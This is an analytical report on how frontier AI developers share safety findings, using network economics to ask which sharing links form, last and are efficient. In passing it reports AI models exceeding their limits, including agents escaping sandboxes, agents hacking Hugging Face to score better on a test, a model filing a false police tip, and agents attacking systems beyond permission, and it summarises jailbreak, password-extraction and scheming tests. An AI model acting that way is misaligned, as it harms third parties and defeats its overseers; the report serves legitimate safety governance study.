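# Safety-information sharing between frontier AI developers as a network: which links form, which last, and whether too little is shared

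## What do frontier developers have to share, and why think of the sharing as a network?

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit. Others, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, do not. These companies compete for customers, but they face many of the same dangers. Users write prompts that get around a model's safeguards, intruders try to steal models, and sometimes a model turns out to have a capability its developer did not want it to have. A safety finding is information about such a danger, or about a remedy, that helps a developer make a model safer or more secure. Developers share some of these findings with one another and keep others to themselves. The economic theory of networks may help to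 show which developers set up sharing arrangements with each other, which arrangements last, and whether developers share too little.

A developer knows much that nobody else is in a position to find out. Only OpenAI can freely test OpenAI's unreleased models, or read the full logs of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools and the internet). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved, for instance by getting round guardrails or escaping a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test them. Many of these incidents had not become public. The companies provoke some of this behaviour on purpose, and most of the incidents have caused no known harm, but together they are still a large body of experience,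 and each company holds its own part of it. As a result, when one organisation discovers a failure, the others often hear nothing of it until it happens to them, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society.

A developer can also miss faults in its own models that a rival's tests would catch. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic's testers found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse in simulated abuse.

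The safety information that frontier developers hold does overlap. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). Two companies at a similar level of capability will probably make similar discoveries some months apart. When they do, sharing mainly lets the second company learn of a problem sooner and avoid repeating the work. Learning sooner matters a good deal because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, models change so fast that a vulnerability can stop mattering within months.

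### Five kinds of finding

Whether a developer will share a finding depends partly on who gains from learning it and how much it reveals about the developer's business. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement to share three kinds of findings, which *FMF Information Sharing* lists as vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Developers also have incidents and mitigation methods to share.

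A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone defeat a model's safeguards or tamper with the model. The best-known example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) observed in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a jailbreak that works on one model sometimes works on another. A developer that finds a jailbreak can patch its own model without telling anyone, so sharing mostly benefits other developers and the people whom misuse would have hurt. A jailbreak is hardly a trade secret, since it reveals little about how the developer builds models, but a rival's sales staff could embarrass the developer by showing it to a customer.

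Threat intelligence covers who the attackers are, how they get in and what traces they leave. It helps whichever developer they attack next, which could be any of them. It is probably the least commercially revealing kind of safety information, since it describes an outsider's methods, although it does show a partner what the sharer's monitoring can detect. Two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have also taken an interest in it, and have proposed a narrow exemption from competition law for safety sharing. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), the bill covers attempts by Chinese companies to exfiltrate data, as well as cyber and biological threats and loss of control over AI systems.

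Safety findings about dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from trade secrets. Dangerous capabilities are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously. A warning helps developers whose models are about to reach the same level, as well as governments and anyone with defences to prepare. But a developer that warns a rival about its unreleased model also reveals what its next product can do. In the cryptography case, the two companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They gave no commercial reason and may have been concerned only with security, but a date would have shown competitors roughly when an unreleased model reached that level.

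Incidents are events in which a model did harm or broke its limits, and near misses are events in which it tried and failed, or in which something else stopped the harm. In the most serious incident OpenAI has acknowledged, in 2026, hundreds of its agents coordinated through a message board and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to do better on a cybersecurity test. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes a near miss from July, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police never received it.

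Developers that train and test agents in similar ways gain most from such reports, because they can avoid the same mistake. Each report reveals some commercial detail, since explaining an incident requires describing the training or testing behind it. The legal and reputational risks of sharing are probably greater than the commercial ones, though they are lower for near misses. The Frontier Model Forum argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reports to government do, because many near misses fall below any sensible threshold for a formal report.

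Mitigation and alignment methods are techniques for making a model resist attack or do what its developer intends. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects their exchange to spread effective techniques quickly, avoid redundant work and raise the minimum standard across the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that safety research competes for limited computing budgets, so developers could save computing resources by not repeating one another's work. The developers that adopt a method benefit, as do their users. However, a technique that makes a model follow its instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The FMF's agreement allows recipients to use what they learn only for safety and security, but engineers who have learned a method for that purpose cannot forget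 it when they work on something else.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged jailbreak repositories and "enhanced safety protocols" in the forum's first year. This fits only roughly with what we would expect if commercial sensitivity alone decided what developers share, which is that they would share threat reports most freely and alignment methods least. The jailbreak repositories match that ordering, but the safety protocols sound closer to methods.

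### Four channels

A developer can pass a finding to one other developer, to the members of an agreement, to a government, or to everybody.

The first of these channels is a private link, a standing arrangement through which two developers can pass safety findings to each other if both consent. The 2025 cross-testing is the nearest public example, but OpenAI (2025) described it as a pilot, and a single exercise is not yet a standing arrangement. Felstead argues that two companies dealing directly can make binding commitments and exchange technical expertise hands-on, while a forum is better suited to high-level principles and some information sharing.

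A developer that joins a members' agreement consents once and can then share information with every other member. The FMF runs the main agreement of this kind. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a hearing that the forum publishes material on frontier risks on its website and also maintains a private channel among its members.

A developer may disclose information to a government voluntarily, for example by briefing an agency on a worrying test result, or because a law requires a report after a defined event. A compulsory report goes only to the government, which decides whether other developers hear of it. Developers' own promises to disclose tend to be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which the developer would "aim to" inform the authorities about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and "may"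 consider telling other organisations. It scored that framework at 50% for information sharing because of this wording.

Open publication is the channel the public sees. For example, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents at once in September 2026 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

Developers may share one finding through several channels, in different degrees of detail. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their cryptographic discoveries to the US government promptly, then told the public that the weaknesses existed, and have published no methods. Anthropic had been more open about a similar finding in July 2026, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained how its researchers had used a model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to attack a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system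 in use.

Two developers have a link when they share information with each other and keep everyone else out, and the link lasts only while both want it. Publication doesn't count, because a developer can publish without a partner's consent and can't choose who reads the result. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which checks companies against promises they made in 2023, likewise counts information as shared with other companies only if it goes beyond public disclosure. A developer could therefore publish a lot and have no links. Links are useful largely because many findings are not safe to publish. A working jailbreak, for example, helps attackers as much as defenders, which is why the FMF plans to distribute some of its tools only through restricted channels.

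### One jailbreak and three developers

In a network, the nodes are participants, here the developers, and each link connects two of them. Six developers can form up to 15 links, since each could pair with five others and 6 × 5 / 2 = 15. Each link may be present or absent, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible networks. We need to study the links together, rather than pair by pair, because what one developer learns from another can change the position of a third.

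Suppose developers A, B and C sell rival models. A discovers a jailbreak, patches its model, and finds that the same prompt works on B's. If A and B form a link and A passes the jailbreak on, B can patch too and avoid losses worth 6 (the numbers are invented). A scandal at B would bring suspicion and regulation on the whole industry, so B's patch is also worth 1 to A and 1 to C. It is worth 5 to the people whom misuse would have harmed. The link costs A and B 2 each in staff time and legal review.

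| | A | B | C | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain when B patches | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Link cost | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the link | −1 | +4 | +1 | +5 |

A would end up 1 worse off, so it declines, and the link does not form because both parties must agree to it. B might change A's mind by offering a payment or a jailbreak of its own in return. Yet the link would have added 4 to the three developers' combined payoff, or 9 if the public is included.

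The effects on C and on the public are externalities, which are effects of a link on someone who is not party to it. They are positive in the table but could be negative. If B's safer model also drew away customers worth 3 to C, C would lose 2 on balance, and the link between A and B would have a negative externality for C.

A public good, such as a published patch, is something that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A jailbreak that A passes privately to B meets only the second condition, because B's use of it leaves just as much for C, but A and B can keep C from seeing it. The industry's better reputation, however, is a public good for the developers even when the link is private, because A and B can't stop C from benefiting from it.

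Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving the cost to others, as C does in the table, collecting 1 and paying nothing. The same temptation can arise earlier, when developers look for jailbreaks. If each expects the other two to pay for the search and publish the patches, all three may wait instead of searching. Felstead quotes a 2019 definition by Amanda Askell and colleagues that covers such cases, which they call collective action problems. Everyone would be better off cooperating, but each believes that defecting serves it better. A's refusal is slightly different, because A is declining to bear a cost that would mostly benefit others, rather than waiting for someone else to pay. Gekker and colleagues argue similarly about protection against attacks by states, where each further layer costs a company more while much of the benefit goes to society at large. They are discussing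 spending on security rather than sharing findings, but the incentive is similar.

Whether the link forms and lasts depends on the separate entries for A and for B. Economists call a network stable, roughly, when no developer wants to drop a link and no pair wants to add one. Whether the developers share too little depends on a sum across the columns. Sharing is under-supplied when there is less of it than would maximise a stated total, either because links are missing or because little information passes along the links that exist.

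People who agree on every gain and cost can still disagree about whether the developers share too little, because they may count different groups in the total. Suppose the harm from the jailbreak would fall almost entirely on outsiders, so that patching saves B 1 instead of 6. The three developers together would then gain 3 from a link that costs 4, so if the total covers only them, having no link is the right amount of sharing. If the total also includes the public's gain of 5, the link is worth 4 after its cost, and without it the developers share too little.

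## Which sharing links exist among the developers today?

The only publicly known standing arrangement for frontier developers to share safety findings privately is the agreement among the six members of the FMF. OpenAI and Anthropic have also worked together directly, though probably not in a way that counts as a standing link. Several developers have channels to governments, through which news about one developer's models sometimes reaches another. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers have no known safety link to any FMF member.

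### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023. They gave it the job of setting up secure channels for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the forum to have a vital role in "coordinating best practices and sharing research on frontier AI safety", according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to *Publications*, the FMF's running list of its papers and news.

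The members did not sign a sharing agreement until March 2025, twenty months after the launch. Part of the delay came from the year the forum spent working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the agreement should cover and what legal protections the companies needed, as described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

That year the forum also helped Anthropic notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks it was publishing, and helped OpenAI do the same for its threat intelligence reports. The forum calls these exchanges "preliminary briefings", which suggests that the researchers heard before the public did, although it gives no dates and doesn't name the recipients. A few days' warning is valuable because it lets defenders patch a jailbreak before publication reveals it to attackers. The sender also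 gives up little, since it is about to publish the information anyway, which may be why the forum began with this simpler kind of sharing.

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, including findings that nobody plans to publish. The forum counts jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) as vulnerabilities. Its capabilities of concern include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

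The Frontier Model Forum's published categories for information sharing don't include a separate one for incidents. If a developer's agent broke out of a test environment, the developer could probably report this as a capability of concern, since these include autonomous behaviour, or as a weakness in the model, but the categories don't require an account of what went wrong. The forum kept the scope narrow on purpose. It explained in May 2026 that it wanted to bring together the teams who work on a few serious risks and give them information they could act on, because it thought this would make companies more likely to keep taking part.

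The agreement does not require members to share, so a company could sign it and pass on nothing. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, described it to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives as a voluntary "side agreement" that all six members have joined. Because the agreement is separate from forum membership, a company could in principle sign it without joining the forum.

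In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had successfully shared information of the kinds the agreement covers. None of its examples, such as the jailbreak repositories, is clearly a warning about a dangerous capability. This is weak evidence that members withhold such warnings, since the forum might have thought them too sensitive to mention.

Forum members have also used the agreement to produce shared guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts, and datasets for testing whether models follow it. Dual-use prompts are requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker, such as a technical question about a pathogen. In its May brief, the forum said the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it did not describe any. These claims all come from the forum itself, and outsiders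 have little to check them against.

Most recently, in November 2026, the forum proposed a common rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the ratings consider how much a jailbreak increases an attacker's capabilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The system is modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for flaws in ordinary software. A shared scale would make the forum's collections of jailbreaks more useful by helping developers decide which ones to fix first.

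### Has the forum begun sharing with non-members?

The forum said in its February 2026 update that it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. There is no public sign that the pilot has begun.

In May the Frontier Model Forum was still "working to expand" the arrangement, and it described the sharing to date as a pilot among its six members. In June, Meserole told Congress only about the members' participation. The forum's page on information sharing lists no outside participants. On 10 September 2026, the latest news item in the forum's publications list was still the February update.

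This silence is only moderate evidence that nothing has happened. The forum described its early briefings about Anthropic's jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports after they had taken place, when it announced the agreement, so it might run a small trial with an outside company for months before mentioning it. The outside company might also prefer to stay anonymous. Still, the forum would have good reason to publicise signing up a well-known rival such as SpaceXAI, so it seems more likely than not that no major developer had joined by September.

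### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two developers that have publicly worked on safety as a pair. In 2025 they tested each other's models, and each relaxed some of the external safety filters on its own models because they would have interfered with the testing. Otherwise, OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on four kinds of behaviour and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

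In one test, OpenAI checked whether models follow their developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. OpenAI hid a password in the model's instructions, told the model to keep it secret, and then tried to trick it into revealing the password. One prompt asked for a poem whose first letters would spell the password out. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores.

The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI traced part of the difference to errors by its own automatic grader. In one scenario, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for these errors.

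The hallucination tests measured how often models make up facts when they can't look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up more facts. Which behavior is better depends on what the user needs, and OpenAI pointed out that so many refusals limit a model's usefulness.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developer did not intend. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned step by step before answering, a useful warning for developers who expect more reasoning to make models safer.

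Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and found that o3 did well and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. The tests included scenarios about whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and "Spirituality & Gratitude". OpenAI wrote that many of the results matched its existing research priorities, and that the unfamiliar scenarios were valuable because they checked its models in less conventional settings. A good part of what OpenAI got from the exercise was therefore confirmation. A developer benefits from knowing that a rival's independent tests agree with its own, but probably less than from learning about a new flaw.

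The comparisons are rough. OpenAI's staff knew their own models far better than they knew Claude. In one set of tests they reused prompts that human testers had developed against particular models, and Claude may have had other weaknesses that these prompts would not reveal. The results also became outdated quickly, since OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when it published them.

The exercise was a pilot rather than a standing link. The two companies published the results, so every other developer could learn from them too. OpenAI hoped that better tools would make "future iterations" easier, but there is no clear public sign of a second round. The companies may also have privately exchanged material such as test prompts or early drafts of the results, but they haven't described doing so.

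Anthropic and OpenAI's joint announcement of 5 December 2026 about weaknesses in cryptography is harder to interpret. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called it "rare". In the statement, which Anthropic published on its website, the companies say they consulted closely with the US government over what to disclose and when. They don't mention telling each other what they had found.

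Each must have known by then that the other had made a discovery of this kind, or they couldn't have written the statement together. Officials who had heard from both companies might have told them. The companies might also have spoken directly, or used the FMF's channel, since offensive hacking is one of the FMF's capabilities of concern. These routes are guesses, and it is also unclear whether the two found the same weaknesses.

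Even telling each other only that they had found something would have been useful. A developer that hears of a rival's similar discovery learns that others can make it too, so it may have less time to fix the problem than it thought. Both companies are moving their systems to newer cryptographic standards by the first half of 2027 and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These matching precautions show that they coordinated what they told the public, but not that they have a regular private channel for sharing findings outside the forum.

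### Other pairs and indirect routes

No other pair of frontier developers has announced anything like the 2025 exercise. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint safety standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported from Anthropic's filings with the US financial regulator. Renting computers from a rival is not a way of sharing safety findings. The contracts might require SpaceX to tell Anthropic about security breaches in its data centres, as such contracts often do, and that would be a narrow sharing link. But this is a guess, because the companies have not discussed those terms publicly.

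Governments connect developers that have no direct link. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers have voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. This brought the number of major companies in its pre-release testing to five, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Google MS xAI CAISI Early Model Access May 2026* (2026). CAISI can therefore compare unreleased models from companies that don't show them to one another. There is no public information on whether it ever tells one company what it learned from another's model.

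Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has passed on at least a little information of this kind. In July 2026 it was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks, and some agents went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. AISI told OpenAI about this on 3 August. AISI had identified 19 such events, of which two involved OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved models from another developer, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI learned that a competitor's models had the same problem, and had it more often in these tests, without the competitor having to tell it. AISI may not have shared the details of those 17 events, but even the count is information about incidents, and the FMF's agreement has no category for that.

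Independent testers may also pass safety information between developers. FAR.AI, a non-profit, tests unreleased models for many frontier developers. Its head, Adam Gleave, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that he also has personal contacts at other developers. Someone in that position will notice when several companies make the same mistake. Confidentiality terms presumably stop testers from sharing specifics, but testers can still apply general lessons from one client to the next, for example by improving their tests.

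### The developers that are missing

SpaceXAI is the most conspicuous absence from the FMF. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* noted in 2026 that it is not a member. By October 2026 its website was using the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, as in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026), but it is the same company, and its model is still Grok.

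Neither SpaceXAI nor the forum appears to have given a reason for the company's absence. The forum says it began with its own members because they are the organisations at the frontier of AI development and those most directly engaged in building solutions. That might explain the absence of a small start-up, but not of a company whose models the US government wants to test before release.

Personal hostility is one possible explanation. Just Security suggests that rivalries between individuals, along with competition, may limit how far the leading companies cooperate, although it doesn't apply this to SpaceXAI in particular. Elon Musk has publicly attacked Anthropic's Claude, and an IBTimes UK headline quoted the words "misanthropic and evil". Yet his company still sells Anthropic computing capacity, so hostility evidently doesn't rule out every agreement between them, at least when one side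 is paying the other tens of billions of dollars. Exchanging jailbreaks would bring in no comparable revenue, so much milder hostility might be enough to prevent it.

SpaceXAI seems open to some cooperation on security. Besides its agreement with CAISI, it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, according to Basenor's *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance*, a vendor's blog post that cites a tweet. The alliance, which began with about 35 partners, develops defensive tools that anyone may use. Publishing these tools contributes to everybody's safety but doesn't create a private channel to another developer. SpaceXAI may be comfortable with governments and open tools but wary of a forum that its competitors founded. It's also possible that SpaceXAI would join the forum on suitable terms but hasn't been asked.

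Smaller developers are also missing, and fear of competition law may partly explain why. Just Security argues that this fear deters developers of all sizes from cooperating, and may deter start-ups most because they have fewer resources for legal review. Its authors helped develop a legislative proposal to remove the legal risk, so they have an interest in this explanation. Smaller developers may also have less to offer. The forum stresses that sharing is reciprocal and depends on trust, and a developer with few security staff and a less capable model will probably receive more findings than it sends.

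A small developer that finds a jailbreak in a larger rival's model can still report it as any outside researcher would, but this often works badly. Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Even FAR.AI, which has good contacts, found that developers disputed how serious a problem was and did not guarantee that they would act on it. The forum's proposed rating system might reduce such disputes if forum members applied it to outside reports.

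No Chinese developer belongs to the FMF or has a known safety link with an American one. American companies and officials see several Chinese developers as a threat and accuse some, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of adversarial distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model in violation of that company's terms of use). Under the FMF's categories, a Chinese developer is more likely to be the subject of a threat report than to receive one.

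The forum has published no rule against Chinese members. Their absence is probably due mainly to mistrust, though the law may also be a reason. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control law, which restricts the transfer of some technologies abroad. If American companies are unsure what they may share with each other, they are unlikely to send a Chinese competitor details of a dangerous capability. Chinese developers may well share findings among themselves, but American companies' publications would not show it.

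### The map, and what outsiders cannot see

The table shows each developer's known sharing links in early December 2026. "None known" means that no link is public, though a private one may exist.

| Developer | FMF sharing agreement | Direct safety work with another developer | Known government channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since March 2025 | With OpenAI: tests in 2025, joint statement in 2026 | Reported cryptographic weaknesses to the US |
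| OpenAI | Since March 2025 | With Anthropic: tests in 2025, joint statement in 2026 | Reported cryptographic weaknesses to the US; AISI tests its models |
| Google | Since March 2025 | None known | US testing agreement, May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Since March 2025 | None known | US testing agreement, May 2026 |
| Amazon | Since March 2025 | None known | Unclear |
| Meta | Since March 2025 | None known | Unclear |
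| SpaceXAI | Not a member; none known | None known | US testing agreement, May 2026 |
| Smaller developers | Not members; none known | None known | Unclear |
| Chinese developers | Not members; none known | None known with American developers | Unclear |

If we count the agreement as a link between every two companies that signed it, the American part of the network has, on paper, 15 of its 21 possible links. The six members are all linked to one another, and SpaceXAI, a large developer, is linked to none of them.

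We know far less about whether anything passes along these links. Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have exchanged results, which accounts for one of the 15. Another eight links join one of these two companies to Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Some of these must have carried the early briefings about jailbreaks and threat reports, but the forum has not named the companies that received them. The remaining six links are among those other four companies. The only evidence that these are used is the forum's general assurance that its members have shared information, and there is no public example of one of the four passing a finding to another.

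The forum's public accounts also leave out how many findings members have shared, how soon after discovery they shared them, and whether some members mostly send while others mostly receive. Informal contact is even harder to observe. Researchers at rival companies may well warn each other by phone, although Just Security reports that company lawyers are reluctant to authorise such direct contact. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident about which developers have agreed to share, but would have trouble telling how often any two of them exchange findings, or whether they ever have.

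## When is a network of links stable, and when is it efficient?

The network of links between developers results from each company's separate decisions about which arrangements to join. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) shows how to work out which networks can last when people choose their own links, and how to compare them with the network that would be best for the members as a group. The model assumes that a link needs the consent of both parties but that either can cut it alone, which is also true of links between developers.

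### What counts as stable, and as efficient

Let g be a network, which is just a list of the pairs that have links. Let g + ij be the same network with a link between developers i and j added, and g − ij the same network with that link removed. Yᵢ(g) is developer i's payoff in network g, after link costs. The network g is pairwise stable if two conditions hold:

1. For every link ij in g, Yᵢ(g) ≥ Yᵢ(g − ij) and Yⱼ(g) ≥ Yⱼ(g − ij).
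2. For every pair ij without a link in g, if Yᵢ(g + ij) > Yᵢ(g), then Yⱼ(g + ij) < Yⱼ(g).

Under the first condition, no developer would gain by cutting one of its links. Under the second, whenever one developer would gain from a new link, the other would lose from it. Jackson and Wolinsky assume that a link forms if it would help one developer and make no difference to the other. In the earlier jailbreak example, B would gain 4 from a link with A, but A would lose 1, so the network without that link meets the second condition.

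A network is efficient if the sum of its members' payoffs is at least as high as in any other network. When the members are developers, this sum leaves out effects on the public. *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks* (Jackson, 2001) also uses a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency. A network fails this standard only if some other network would be better for every member, which makes failing it a more serious fault.

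Jackson notes that a link in these models is either present or absent. This limits how well the models describe developers, because two companies that exchange findings every week look the same as two that signed an agreement and have never used it.

### The connections model

To predict anything, we need to know how each developer's payoff depends on the network. Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model describes people who pass information along their links, so it is a natural first model of safety sharing. Developer i's payoff is

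Yᵢ(g) = (the sum of δ^d(i,j) over every developer j that i can reach) − c × (the number of i's own links).

Here d(i,j) is the smallest number of links between i and j, c is the link cost, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. A direct partner is worth δ, a partner's partner δ², and so on. If A, B, C and D form a chain and δ is 0.5, then A gets 0.5 from B, 0.25 from C and 0.125 from D, minus c for its one link. The declining values could represent a jailbreak report that arrives late and with less detail after passing through two companies.

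The model assumes that developers pass on what they hear, which a confidentiality clause might forbid. If information travelled only one step, each link would be worth δ − c to each of its two parties, whatever other links existed. Pairs would form every link for which c was less than δ, and this would also be efficient for the developers. So any conflict between stability and efficiency in this model comes from second-hand information, which benefits developers who are not party to the link.

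Jackson and Wolinsky worked out which network is efficient at each link cost. In the complete network, every pair of the N developers has a link. In the star, the only links are between one developer, the centre, and each of the others. The empty network has no links.

| Link cost c | Range for N = 6, δ = 0.5 | Efficient for the developers | Pairwise stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below δ − δ² | Below 0.25 | Complete network | Only the complete network |
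| Between δ − δ² and δ | 0.25 to 0.5 | Star | The star, and often other networks too |
| Between δ and δ + ((N − 2)/2)δ² | 0.5 to 1.0 | Star | The empty network; any other stable network gives each connected developer at least two links |
| Above δ + ((N − 2)/2)δ² | Above 1.0 | Empty network | The empty network; any other stable network is inefficient |

The first threshold is δ − δ², the gain from getting information directly instead of second-hand. Two developers who share a partner but have no link of their own already get δ² from each other. A direct link would raise this to δ, so they want one if it costs less than the difference.

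Above that threshold, it is wasteful to pay for a link just to shorten a path from two steps to one. The best network then uses as few links as possible while keeping everyone within two steps of everyone else. It takes at least N − 1 links to connect N developers, and the star is the only network that manages it with N − 1 links and no path longer than two. Its total payoff is

(N − 1)(2δ − 2c) + (N − 1)(N − 2)δ²,

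where the first part is the value of the direct links after costs and the second is the value of everything that passes through the centre. This total reaches zero when c = δ + ((N − 2)/2)δ², and beyond that point the developers do best with no links.

A star stops being stable earlier, at c = δ. Its centre gets only δ from each link, because the centre's partners have no other partners whose findings they could pass on. Once c exceeds δ, the centre loses on every link and cuts them all, even though the star as a whole may still be worth a great deal.

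### Six developers in a star or a ring

Suppose there are six developers, with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6. The table compares four networks they could form. In a ring, each developer is linked to two neighbours, and the six links form a closed loop.

| Network | Links | Payoff of each developer | Total for the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 | Centre −0.5, the others 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Ring | 6 | 0.425 | 2.55 |
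| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | 15 | −0.5 | −3.0 |

The star is efficient. Each outer developer gets 0.5 from the centre and 0.25 from each of the other four outer developers, and loses 0.6 on its link, for a net gain of 0.9. The centre gets 0.5 and loses 0.6 on each of its five links. It gains 0.1 by cutting a link, so it cuts them until none remain.

The empty network is stable, because the first link would give each party 0.5 and cost each of them 0.6.

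The ring is stable too, which is less obvious. Each developer has two others at one step, two at two steps and one at three, so its payoff is

2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.125 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.425.

If a developer cuts one of its links, the ring becomes a line with that developer at one end. The other five are now one, two, three, four and five steps away, and its payoff is

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 − 0.6 = 0.36875.

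It has saved 0.6 in costs but lost about 0.656 in information, so it would rather keep the link.

A developer could instead add a link. A link to the developer opposite raises that developer's value to it from 0.125 to 0.5, a gain of 0.375, and shortens none of its other paths. A link to a developer two steps away raises that developer's value from 0.25 to 0.5 and brings the opposite developer one step closer, which adds 0.125, so the total gain is again 0.375. Neither link is worth adding, because each costs 0.6.

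The efficient network is therefore unstable, and neither of the two stable networks we have found is efficient. The empty network is not even Pareto efficient, because every developer would be better off in the ring. But any pair that formed the first link would be worse off.

The ring is also fragile. It is stable only while c lies between 0.375 and about 0.656. If one developer leaves for a reason outside the model, such as a merger, the other five are left in a line. The two at the ends could link to form a ring of five, but each would get 0.3 in that ring, less than the 0.3375 it gets in the line. The developer next to the end of the line gets only 0.5 from the one at the end, which is less than c, so it cuts that link. The next developer along then does the same, and so on until no links remain.

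Unreliable partners make it harder for links to form. *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (2026) extends the model to networks whose members sometimes fail, and shows that the empty network is then stable whenever c ≥ p²δ, where p is the chance that each member works. With δ = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.5 when members never fail to 0.405 when p = 0.9.

Nobody has measured δ or c for the real developers, so none of these numbers is an estimate for them. The six members of the FMF have all 15 possible links, at least on paper. In the model, with δ = 0.5, six developers would keep all 15 only if c were below 0.25. One agreement that covers five partners could plausibly bring c that low for each partner, since the lawyers have to negotiate it only once. Or the members may stay for reasons the model leaves out, such as reputation.

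### Can a different division of the payoff remove the conflict?

In the connections model, each developer keeps whatever its position in the network brings it. The total could be divided differently, but Jackson and Wolinsky proved that no division with two reasonable-looking properties can always make an efficient network stable.

The first property, anonymity, means that a member's payoff depends on its position and on what the various networks are worth, not on its identity. The second, component balance, means that each component divides exactly what it produces among its own members. A component is a group whose members are all connected, directly or through others, and have no links to anyone outside. The theorem shows that, with three or more members, for any rule with both properties there is some assignment of values to networks under which no efficient network is pairwise stable.

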